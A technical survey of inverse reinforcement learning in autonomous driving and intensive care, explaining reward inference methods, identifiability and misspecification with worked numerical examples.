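# Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving and Healthcare

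## Learning a reward from demonstrations in driving and medicine

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses a record of someone's decisions to infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what that person is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that gets a high reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. Researchers have since applied IRL to taxi routes, helicopter aerobatics, city driving and intensive care.

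In driving and medicine, the inferred reward is usually given to a planner, software that picks the actions with the highest reward, to steer a car or recommend a dose. Robustness here means how well the resulting behaviour works when the records are incomplete, the assumptions about the person demonstrating are wrong, or conditions have changed since the recording.

### The vocabulary, on a freeway ramp and in intensive care

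Nearly all of this work describes the situation as a Markov decision process, whose parts are easiest to see in an example. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a car joining a congested freeway from a ramp. The *state* is everything about the moment that bears on what happens next: where the merging car is, how fast it is going, how large the gaps are. The *actions* are what the driver can do about it, such as braking or accelerating gently. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *transition model*, also called the dynamics, gives the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. (On the ramp it has to cover whether the driver behind will make room.) Each step brings a reward r, and the *return* is the total over the whole sequence, with later rewards scaled down:

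return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applies the same framework to patients on a ventilator. The state has 13 variables at ten-minute intervals, including heart rate, respiration rate, blood acidity, oxygen settings, age and weight. Each of the eight possible actions combines a choice to keep the patient on the ventilator or take them off with one of four levels of the sedative propofol. The transition model represents the patient's physiology by giving the probability of each possible next state after an action, such as lighter sedation. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for stable vital signs, successful removal from the ventilator and time spent on it, with seven weights that sum to one.

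Even a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step (an illustrative figure) reduces the weight of a reward that arrives a day later to about 0.24. A policy that maximised such a return would give little weight to whether the patient needs the breathing tube back the next day.

The *demonstrator* is the driver or clinician whose recorded decisions are the training data. IRL takes the recorded states and actions, and usually a transition model, and infers the reward.

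### Why not write the reward by hand?

People have tried to specify rewards for driving by hand, and it is difficult. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could put numbers on these trade-offs. Arora and Doshi give an example of a hand-made reward for merging, which gives +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for an action that drives them apart. This reward leaves out the gap between the cars, so the designer adds a term for the gap, and then another for the car behind.

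Each new term in a hand-tuned reward disturbs the balance among the old ones. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), who built the road-tested planner DriveIRL, report in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that improving a hand-tuned planner in one area often makes it worse in another. For example, a penalty for closeness that is high enough to stop the car from tailgating may also stop it from merging, because every gap in dense traffic now scores as too tight. Good drivers also respect things that are hard to write down at all, such as the social norms that a review of traffic modelling, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), lists alongside speed, comfort and safety.

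Medicine poses a different difficulty because hospital records contain what the clinician did and what the monitors read, but usually, as Yu and colleagues note, nothing explicit about what the clinician was trading off. Keeping a patient on a ventilator too long raises costs, while removing the tube too early makes complications more likely. Yu and colleagues had guidelines from a Pennsylvania hospital that set thresholds for removing the tube, such as a heart rate of at most 130 and a respiratory rate of at most 30. Those thresholds determine when a patient qualifies, but not how much instability is worth an hour off the machine. Besides survival, a 2025 review, *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, lists tolerability, ease of compliance, cost and quality of life as goals, and warns that short-term benefit can directly contradict long-term benefit.

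### Copying the actions directly

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use the same records, and anyone proposing IRL should explain why it is not enough. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving systems, divides imitation learning into IRL and behavioural cloning. Cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. In the medical notation of *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), it estimates p(A | S), the probability that clinicians give treatment A to a patient in state S. It needs no reward or transition model, and it doesn't require that the clinician was optimising anything.

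Cloning copies errors along with skill. According to *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, early clinical imitation methods mimicked every clinician action as if it were optimal. In driving, a cloned driver's errors can also compound. A small error puts the car slightly outside its training data, where the driver makes a larger one. Phan-Minh and colleagues call this a fundamental issue with direct imitation, though they also describe remedies, such as training on artificially disturbed examples.

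The case for IRL is that a reward is compact and transfers well to new environments. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the preferences behind it still apply. Abbeel and Ng gave early evidence for compactness using a 128-by-128 grid with a few rewarding regions. Their method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a baseline that copied the expert's move in squares seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. This baseline was weak, and the IRL method also had the grid's transition model, so the experiment is better evidence that IRL can work than that behavioral cloning fails.

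### Matching features

Most explanations of IRL begin with Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

In driving, φ₁ might be 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might be 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane. The weights w are unknown. Each policy has an average discounted total for each feature, and these totals form a list of k numbers, μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's expected return is w₁μ₁ + … + w_kμ_k. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same expected return whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals also matches the demonstrator's performance, without learning what the demonstrator valued. If the learner's list is within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their expected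 returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more than one.

The algorithm goes like this:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Start from an arbitrary policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
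5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin falls below ε.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. They then tested it in a simple highway simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. For the "nice" style, the collision weight was −0.077 and the right-hand lane had the highest weight among the lanes, as expected. For the "nasty" style, in which the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. In the fifth style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The algorithm reproduced this behavior faithfully and gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81. But it also gave the right lane −0.51 and the left lane −0.28, although nothing in the description of that style makes the right lane worse than the left. Abbeel and Ng stated that their theory guarantees nothing about the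 weights.

Feature matching can also fail. Yu and colleagues tried it first on their ventilator records, but the policy never converged. They blamed features tied to length of stay and the number of intubations, which don't separate expert from inexpert decisions because they depend on factors such as bed shortages.

### The maximum-entropy rule

Many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, so something has to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that matches the totals and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, in the technical sense of having the greatest entropy. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

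P(trajectory) = exp(reward of trajectory) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards mean equal probabilities, and better trajectories are exponentially more likely. This is a *behavioural model*, an assumption linking a person's reward to that person's actions. It lets the demonstrator be inconsistent, which real drivers are.

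Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry and can make one of three manoeuvres, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the model's probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that the rewards come from two features, progress with a weight of +1 and harshness with a weight of −1, and that in ten such encounters the demonstrator followed gently eight times and made each of the other two manoeuvres once.

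| Manoeuvre | Progress | Harshness | Starting reward | Starting probability | After one update | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off and follow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Overtake through a tight gap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Fitting means choosing weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the direction in which to move each weight is the demonstrator's average for that feature minus the model's. The demonstrator averaged 2.0 units of progress and 0.3 of harshness. The model's averages at the starting weights are 2.15 and 0.58. So the progress weight should fall by something proportional to 0.15 and the harshness weight by something proportional to 0.28. One full step takes them to 0.85 and −1.28. Repeating this brings them to 0.69 and −1.39, where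 the averages agree and the updates stop. At the start one unit of harshness cancelled one unit of progress; it now cancels two. That exchange rate is what the fitting has learned. (Adding 100 to all three rewards would leave every probability unchanged, a small instance of the general fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour.)

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a larger application of the approach, a 2024 Google Maps project that fitted 360 million parameters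 to 110 million trips.

The formula suits road maps because turning left reliably puts a car on the left-hand street. Patients respond to treatment less predictably. Ziebart and colleagues handled chance by assuming that it has little effect on behaviour, which is hard to believe of a clinician adjusting sedation. Rawat and Rust explain that entropy over whole trajectories includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices, which biases the model towards risk-seeking. A version from 2010, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the actions.

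### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum-entropy IRL, as usually run, returns one set of weights. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability for every candidate reward. The method starts from a prior, meaning probabilities assigned before seeing any data. It then needs the likelihood of each recorded action under each candidate reward R, which they took to be

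P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

Here Q* is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterward, and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. The demonstrator acts at random when α is zero and almost perfectly when α is very large. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated probabilities. There are too many possible reward functions to list, so the computer samples them with a long random walk that visits probable ones more often, then averages the samples.

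The lorry example shows why this is useful. If the only candidates are the starting weights (+1, −1) and the fitted weights (0.69, −1.39), each with a prior probability of one half, and α is 1, then the ten recorded choices favour the fitted weights by only two to one. Ten decisions are very little evidence about the relative weight of progress and harshness, and reporting only the best-fitting answer hides this uncertainty. A hundred decisions in the same proportions would put the odds near 950 to one.

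The two methods also treat inconsistent demonstrations differently. Ramachandran and Amir treat inconsistency as error by someone aiming for the optimum, and their formula models that error one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues point out an odd result of this approach. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road, scoring one turn at a time gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Scoring whole routes, as Ziebart's method does, gives each a probability of one third.

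Ramachandran and Amir proved that a planner with a posterior over reward functions can minimise its expected loss by optimising the average reward. This is convenient, but averaging discards information about how much the plausible rewards disagree. A drug that is excellent under half of the posterior and disastrous under the other half gets the same middling score as a drug that is mediocre under every plausible reward.

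### What a planner does with a reward error

A reward that overrates one manoeuvre in a hundred can cause errors on far more than one trip in a hundred, because the planner picks the manoeuvre with the highest score and so tends to pick overrated ones. A model that only predicts a driver's route does not amplify its errors in this way.

In the lorry example, passing on the hard shoulder was not among the options when the weights were fitted. If this option is added with progress 5 and harshness 1, the fitted weights give it a reward of 5 × 0.69 − 1.39, or about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for following gently. A planner that maximises reward will then take the shoulder every time. Although the two features fitted the demonstrator's choices exactly, neither accounts for the possibility of a broken-down car around the bend.

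Small scoring errors can also cause problems, even when the reward has no single gross omission. DriveIRL typically scores 50 to 150 candidate paths at a time. If 100 candidates were equally good and their scores carried independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Real errors are not independent, so the figure is only indicative, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate generally favours overestimates. Arora and Doshi make the related point that two rewards which agree almost everywhere but differ on a few state-action pairs may produce considerably different behaviour.

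A mistake in the learned reward is harder to catch in medicine, because a treatment policy usually learns from old records and cannot safely try a new drug to see what happens. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on the reward, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes. Cloning is not safe either, since its small errors also compound, but it does not optimise a reward and so is not pushed towards the worst errors.

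### Imitating someone and knowing what they wanted

People infer rewards from demonstrations either to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour or to learn what the demonstrator wanted. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that whether the inferred preferences are the real ones hardly matters for imitation, so long as they help reproduce the behaviour, but is crucial for understanding a person's intentions. Ramachandran and Amir had already evaluated the two separately, measuring imitation by the return lost when acting on the inferred reward, and understanding by the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

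*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which doctors give treatment A to every patient with low blood pressure and treatment B to every patient with high blood pressure, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL might infer that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors are choosing badly. This accurately summarises how often doctors prescribe each treatment but is wrong about what they wanted. A policy that maximised the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients for whom the doctors had chosen A.

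Each purpose also calls for different evidence. Researchers can test imitation by holding back some trips or patients and counting how often the model correctly predicts what the demonstrator did. The Pittsburgh taxi result is good evidence of this kind. It doesn't establish that the learned penalty for a left turn matches the one taxi drivers apply, since other rewards could predict the same routes. Checking that directly would require the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring how much value, under the true reward, is lost by following the learned policy, but they concede that this works only on test problems where the true reward is known.

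Clinical applications also assume that clinicians' behaviour encodes a coherent reward, as *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) states explicitly. A treatment policy meant to improve on clinicians needs the true reward, unlike a car that only has to behave like local drivers on familiar roads. The policy will depart from clinicians' decisions wherever the inferred reward favours a different choice, and their records can't be used to check it at those points.

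## Proofs about what behaviour leaves unknown about the reward

Longer records alone would not show what a demonstrator wanted. Even if an observer knew a doctor's policy exactly, including the probability of every treatment for every kind of patient, several different rewards would still explain it equally well. This is called *partial identifiability*, and the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour make up the *feasible set*.

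Which rewards belong to the set depends on the behavioural model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the common cases. If the demonstrator is assumed to act optimally, the set contains every reward under which no policy earns more than the demonstrator's. This includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same. Under the maximum-entropy model, the set contains only rewards that would produce exactly the observed action probabilities, so the zero reward is in the set only if the demonstrator chose actions at random.

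Most IRL methods pick one reward from the set that fits the demonstrations and plan with it as though it were the demonstrator's own. Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing justifies the choice, and that these methods don't estimate how much worse the plan would be if the choice were wrong. They propose planning for the worst reward in the set instead. The loss from a wrong choice depends on how much the best actions differ between rewards in the set, which depends on where the planner will act.

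### Three changes that leave behaviour the same

Let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a given transition model and discount rate, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

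R′ = cR, with c > 0

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every return in proportion, so the best policy stays the same. But it changes the behaviour of a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Doubling the rewards 2, 1 and 0 in the lorry example raises the probability of following gently from 0.67 to 0.87. An observer could work out the scale if they knew how noisy the driver's choices were, but nobody knows this. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that strong preferences with a lot of noise produce the same choices as weak preferences with little noise. A learned penalty of −5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other learned weights.

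*Potential shaping* attaches an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward gives the demonstrator γΦ on entering a state and subtracts Φ on leaving it one step later. The two terms cancel because the subtraction is discounted by one more step. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no choice of action can change it. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

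*Redistribution over next states* raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the average fixed:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

Here E averages over the next states S′ that can follow action a in state s. If a next state has probability zero, the reward for reaching it can take any value without changing the average.

Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a known noise level determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The same is true of a Boltzmann demonstrator, their name for someone who follows Ramachandran and Amir's formula. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so a planner can safely use any reward in the feasible set there. This assumes unlimited data and an exactly correct behavioural model.

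A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who never does. If a doctor sometimes chooses the second-best drug and almost never the third, those frequencies indicate how much worse the doctor considers each one. This information is missing when the doctor always picks the best drug. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in tiny problems, optimal behaviour does not in general determine how the remaining policies rank.

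Comparing policies in the same environment does not require knowing the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities can be used instead. It differs from the true reward only by a form of shaping, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in that environment. To pick a single reward from the feasible set, researchers add a convention, such as giving a reference action a reward of zero in every state. In a hospital, that could mean scoring "no treatment" the same for a stable patient and a dying one. This does not affect comparisons between policies on the same ward, but the resulting reward is a poor guide to what doctors would want elsewhere.

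### The same car on a wetter road

Suppose, for example, that a car approaching a junction can either slow down early or brake late. On a dry road, braking late stops the car with probability 0.9 and makes it skid with probability 0.1. Reward A gives 0 for stopping and −10 for skidding, while reward B gives −1 in either case. Both give −2 for slowing down early. Rain then raises the probability of a skid to 0.5.

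| Option | Average reward, dry road | Average reward, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Brake late, reward A | −1 | −5 |
| Brake late, reward B | −1 | −1 |
| Slow early, either reward | −2 | −2 |

On the dry road, both rewards favour late braking by the same margin. A maximum-entropy driver would brake late 73% of the time under either, so even a million observed dry-road approaches could not show which reward the driver has. On the wet road, the driver brakes late about 5% of the time under reward A, but still 73% of the time under reward B. A planner that simply maximises reward B always brakes late there and skids at half the junctions.

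Much smaller changes than this heavy rain can cause the same problem. Reward C gives +99 for stopping and −901 for skidding, which also averages −1 on the dry road. If the probability of a skid rises from 0.10 to 0.11, perhaps because the tyres have worn a little, the average falls to −11 and a planner using C slows early. A planner using A or B would still brake late.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically and a small distance guarantees a small loss from using one in place of the other. They prove the general result that if the transition model changes at all, even in a single state, the feasible set learned under the old model has a spread of 1 under the new one, whatever behaviour the observer saw. They illustrate this with a slippery grid on which a move to the right lands one square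 to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. They construct two rewards that agree on this grid, both favouring moves to the right. On a grid where every move goes as intended, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

Changing the discount rate has the same effect, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. Suppose a patient can go from intensive care straight to an ordinary ward for a reward of 1, or go first to a step-down unit (a ward with intermediate monitoring) and then to the ordinary ward, with a reward of 0 for each move. The direct route is better by 1. Now apply shaping with γ = 0.99 and Φ = 100 for the step-down unit and 0 elsewhere. Moving into the unit has a reward of 99 and moving out has a reward of −100, so the detour is still worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. With a discount rate of 0.95, the detour is worth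 99 − 0.95 × 100 = 4, which is more than the direct route's 1, so a planner would send every patient through the step-down unit. Clinical notes do not record discount rates, and van der Laan and colleagues treat the rate as known because recovering it from choices requires further assumptions or other sources of information.

These theorems concern the worst reward in the set, and a sensible engineer would reject reward C immediately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) formalises that judgement by limiting how large rewards can be. It then proves that, if a small loss is tolerated, a reward learned in one environment works approximately in environments close enough to it. In the braking example, suppose every outcome is worth between −10 and 10. The two outcomes then differ by at most 20,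 so one extra percentage point of skidding changes the value of late braking by at most 0.2, which is too little to close the gap of 1. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which places no limit on the size of rewards. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the limit, which someone has to choose without help from the demonstrations.

Another option is to let rewards depend only on the state and the action. This rules out redistribution, but Skalse and Abate warn that it helps only when the true reward has that form. In the braking example, late braking would then be worth −1 whether or not the car skids, which is reward B. If the driver's true reward is A, the restriction removes the ambiguity but gives the wrong reward.

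### Crashes and doses that are missing from the records

Good drivers rarely crash, so a set of good demonstrations may contain no crashes at all. The maximum-entropy update then has an awkward property. Let φ be 1 for a manoeuvre that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, with weight w. The update from the lorry example, demonstrated average minus model average, is the slope of the average log-likelihood L:

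∂L/∂w = 0 − P(crash)

If at least one candidate manoeuvre includes a crash, P(crash) is above zero for every finite w, so the slope is always negative and the fit keeps improving as w decreases towards minus infinity. If no candidate includes a crash, P(crash) and the slope are both zero, and w stays at its starting value.

In practice engineers stop the slide with a regulariser, a term that penalises large weights. A common choice subtracts (λ/2)w² from L, where λ sets the strength. The weight then settles where

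P(crash) = λ|w|

Suppose the exponentials of the safe candidates' rewards add up to 10, and each crashing candidate would have a reward of 0 if it were not for the crash penalty. The same crash-free demonstrations then give these penalties:

| Regulariser strength λ | No crashing candidates | One crashing candidate | Ten crashing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

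All the differences in the table come from the engineer's settings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm also lowers the reward of anything the learner does more often than the demonstrator does, but it uses a fixed limit on the total size of the rewards instead of the regulariser.

Crash-free records rule out very small penalties. With one crashing candidate, a thousand crash-free decisions are hard to reconcile with a penalty below about 3.5. Above that, they provide hardly any information about the penalty's size. A penalty of 500 makes the thousand decisions only about twice as likely as a penalty of 5 does, yet the choice between the two can change what a planner does. A manoeuvre with a 1% chance of a crash has an expected penalty of 0.05 under the smaller value and 5 under the larger, so if it saves time worth 1 unit, the planner takes it only under the smaller value.

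Drivers reveal something about the penalty they place on a crash when they accept a slightly riskier gap to save time, but an observer must know how risky the gap was to use that evidence. If a driver is indifferent between saving 1 unit and avoiding an extra crash risk of 1 in 100,000, the implied penalty is 100,000. If the transition model overestimates the risk as 1 in 10,000, the implied penalty is only 10,000.

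In healthcare, the same problem arises with a dose that no one prescribed. The proofs by van der Laan and colleagues assume that every action has some minimum probability in every state, because they use log-probabilities as rewards. A dose that doctors choose 1% of the time gets a reward of −4.6, one they choose once in a million times gets −13.8, and one they never choose gets minus infinity. If a small sample contains no instance of the dose, it cannot show whether doctors choose it rarely or never. Even if they chose it for 1% of such patients, a sample of 200 would contain no instance of it about 13% of the time.

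Engineers can set a crash penalty by hand because everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but the absence of a dose from the records doesn't show whether doctors avoid it because it is dangerous, because the pharmacy doesn't stock it, or because the protocol was written before anyone had tried it. A reward defined on doses treats all three as dislike. A reward defined on outcomes such as blood pressure instead scores the unused dose using the transition model's prediction of its effects, which the records can't verify. If that prediction is too favourable, as it easily could be, the planner would recommend the dose.

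### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the same driver in the rain would separate rewards A and B quickly. If the driver slowed early on the first three wet approaches, that alone would favour A by 44 to 1. With enough data the observer can solve for the reward directly. Let x be the reward for stopping and y the reward for skidding, with slowing early fixed at −2. The driver's choice frequencies then give one equation for each road:

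0.9x + 0.1y = −1 (dry)

0.5x + 0.5y = −5 (wet)

The only solution is x = 0 and y = −10, which is reward A.

A second demonstrator with the same reward can shrink the feasible set, because the true reward has to be compatible with both sets of behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two maximum-entropy demonstrators who share a reward determine it up to an added constant if their transition models or discount rates are suitably different. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exact conditions for this.

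Those proofs assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Finite data give only estimates, and estimation errors matter more when the environments are similar. Suppose the observer misjudges the gap between the two equations' right-hand sides by 0.05. With skid probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the error in y − x is 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13. If the second road had a skid probability of 0.11, the error would be 0.05/0.01, or 5, when the true value is −10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which two environments meet the condition for exact identification, yet the true reward with its sign reversed fits both demonstrators almost perfectly. Actions have no effect on what happens next in one of these environments and hardly any in the other.

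Instead of the yes-or-no condition, they use the angle θ between the reward changes that behaviour does not reveal in one environment and those it does not reveal in the other. A reward that nearly fits both demonstrators can be used in any other environment with a loss at most proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). They tested this on a simulated grid where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind. They concede that the constants in the guarantee tend to be large. For the standard form of entropy, the constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount rate γ is 0.99, so the bound is of little use for predicting the actual loss in long problems.

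If demonstrations are hard to obtain, it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments, then ask for demonstrations where they expect to learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their maze experiments, the method often picked mazes with no route to any goal, because a demonstrator who wanders evenly there shows that the non-goal squares are all worth the same.

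Their results also bear on the standard argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a copied policy. In one experiment, learning a reward had an advantage over behavioural cloning only when the demonstrations came from varied environments. They used randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the largest loss across 1,000 environments that none of the methods had seen. When the training environments differed by similar amounts, the loss was 0.03 for a reward learned with their method and about 0.03 for one learned by taking the environments in turn. It was 0.18 for a reward learned in a single environment and 0.15 for behavioural cloning in a single environment. With a more uneven collection of environments, the single-environment reward again did worse than cloning, at 0.24 against 0.20.

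Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and only a better choice of environments can reduce it.

### Do roads and hospitals supply such data?

Driving provides varied environments, since the same commuter drives the same route in sunshine, rain and snow, with a full car and an empty one. Villin and colleagues mention that researchers can also vary road conditions easily in driving simulators. But the proofs also require the reward to be the same in every environment, and the observer to know each transition model. A driver who is late for work on a wet Monday may have a different reward from the same driver on a dry Sunday. Solving the two equations above would then combine the two rewards into one that matches neither.

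Engineers would normally record wetness as part of the state, so wet and dry roads become two regions of one environment. The wet-road data then help only if we also assume that the same reward weights apply in both regions. That assumption is reasonable for the penalty for skidding, but less so for the reward for arriving on time.

Varied weather doesn't solve the crash problem either, because good drivers avoid crashing in the rain too. A simulator can show what people do when they are about to lose control, or let them crash. But a simulated crash doesn't hurt anyone, so people's reward in the simulator may differ from their reward on the road.

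Hospitals are a harder case. Patients differ in ways that change the transition model. For example, someone with failing kidneys clears many drugs slowly, so the same dose has a different effect. However, doctors may also have different aims for such a patient, and researchers cannot collect demonstrations on demand at a chosen level of kidney function. Pooling records from several hospitals adds variety in staffing, equipment and bed supply, but these affect doctors' aims as well as what happens to patients. If two intensive care units have similar patients and protocols, on the other hand, data from the second may add little to data from the first.

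The experiments by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and by Villin and colleagues avoid all of these difficulties. They used small simulated worlds with known transition models, and their computed demonstrators followed the assumed behavioural model and pursued the same reward in every world.

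## Proofs about wrong assumptions on how people decide

The proofs about partial identifiability assume that the observer has the right behavioural model, but nobody has such a model of real people. Drivers misjudge stopping distances, clinicians fall back on habit, and both may care more about the next few minutes than a consistent planner would. *Misspecification* is a difference between the assumed model and how the demonstrator decides. Some researchers have proved that even a tiny misspecification can remove any useful guarantee about the inferred reward. Others have proved, under stronger assumptions and for different kinds of reward, that a small misspecification does only limited harm.

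### What the analyst assumes

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Most IRL research uses one of these:

- *Optimality*: the demonstrator always takes the best action, choosing evenly between ties.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the demonstrator favours better actions according to Ramachandran and Amir's formula, with β in place of α.
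- *Maximum causal entropy*: the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness at every step.

Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators both choose actions partly at random. The Boltzmann demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, while the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator accounts for the randomness of those choices.

Let g be the function that the demonstrator really follows and f the one the analyst assumes. Each includes a discount rate and a transition model as well as a rule for choosing actions. The analyst observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and looks for a reward R_h that satisfies

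f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to g if, for every R*, every R_h that solves this equation is within a distance ε of R*. They also require that the same bound hold when f is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can, since otherwise the equation might have no solution.

More data does not fix this kind of error; it only makes the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward inferred under a wrong behavioural model is still well defined, but need not be the person's own.

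### Measuring how wrong a reward is

The definition needs a distance between rewards, but subtracting one from the other is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but preserves the ranking, while a change as small as replacing 0.001 with −0.001 can reverse it.

The 0-to-1 distance in Skalse and Abate's proofs about changed environments is called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. It first removes any differences due to potential shaping or redistribution over next states by replacing each reward with the smallest one that those changes can reach. It then rescales both rewards to length one and takes half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 1 means the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

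The lorry example gives a feel for the scale. For a single decision, the first step amounts to subtracting the average from each reward. The distances between the starting rewards and some others are:

| Follow | Overtake | Brake hard | STARC distance from (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 101 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

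The second row shows the fitted rewards. A distance of 0.5 can mean that the two worst options have swapped places, which doesn't affect a planner that always picks the best option, or that the two best have swapped, which makes the planner overtake through a tight gap. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, although by their formula orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

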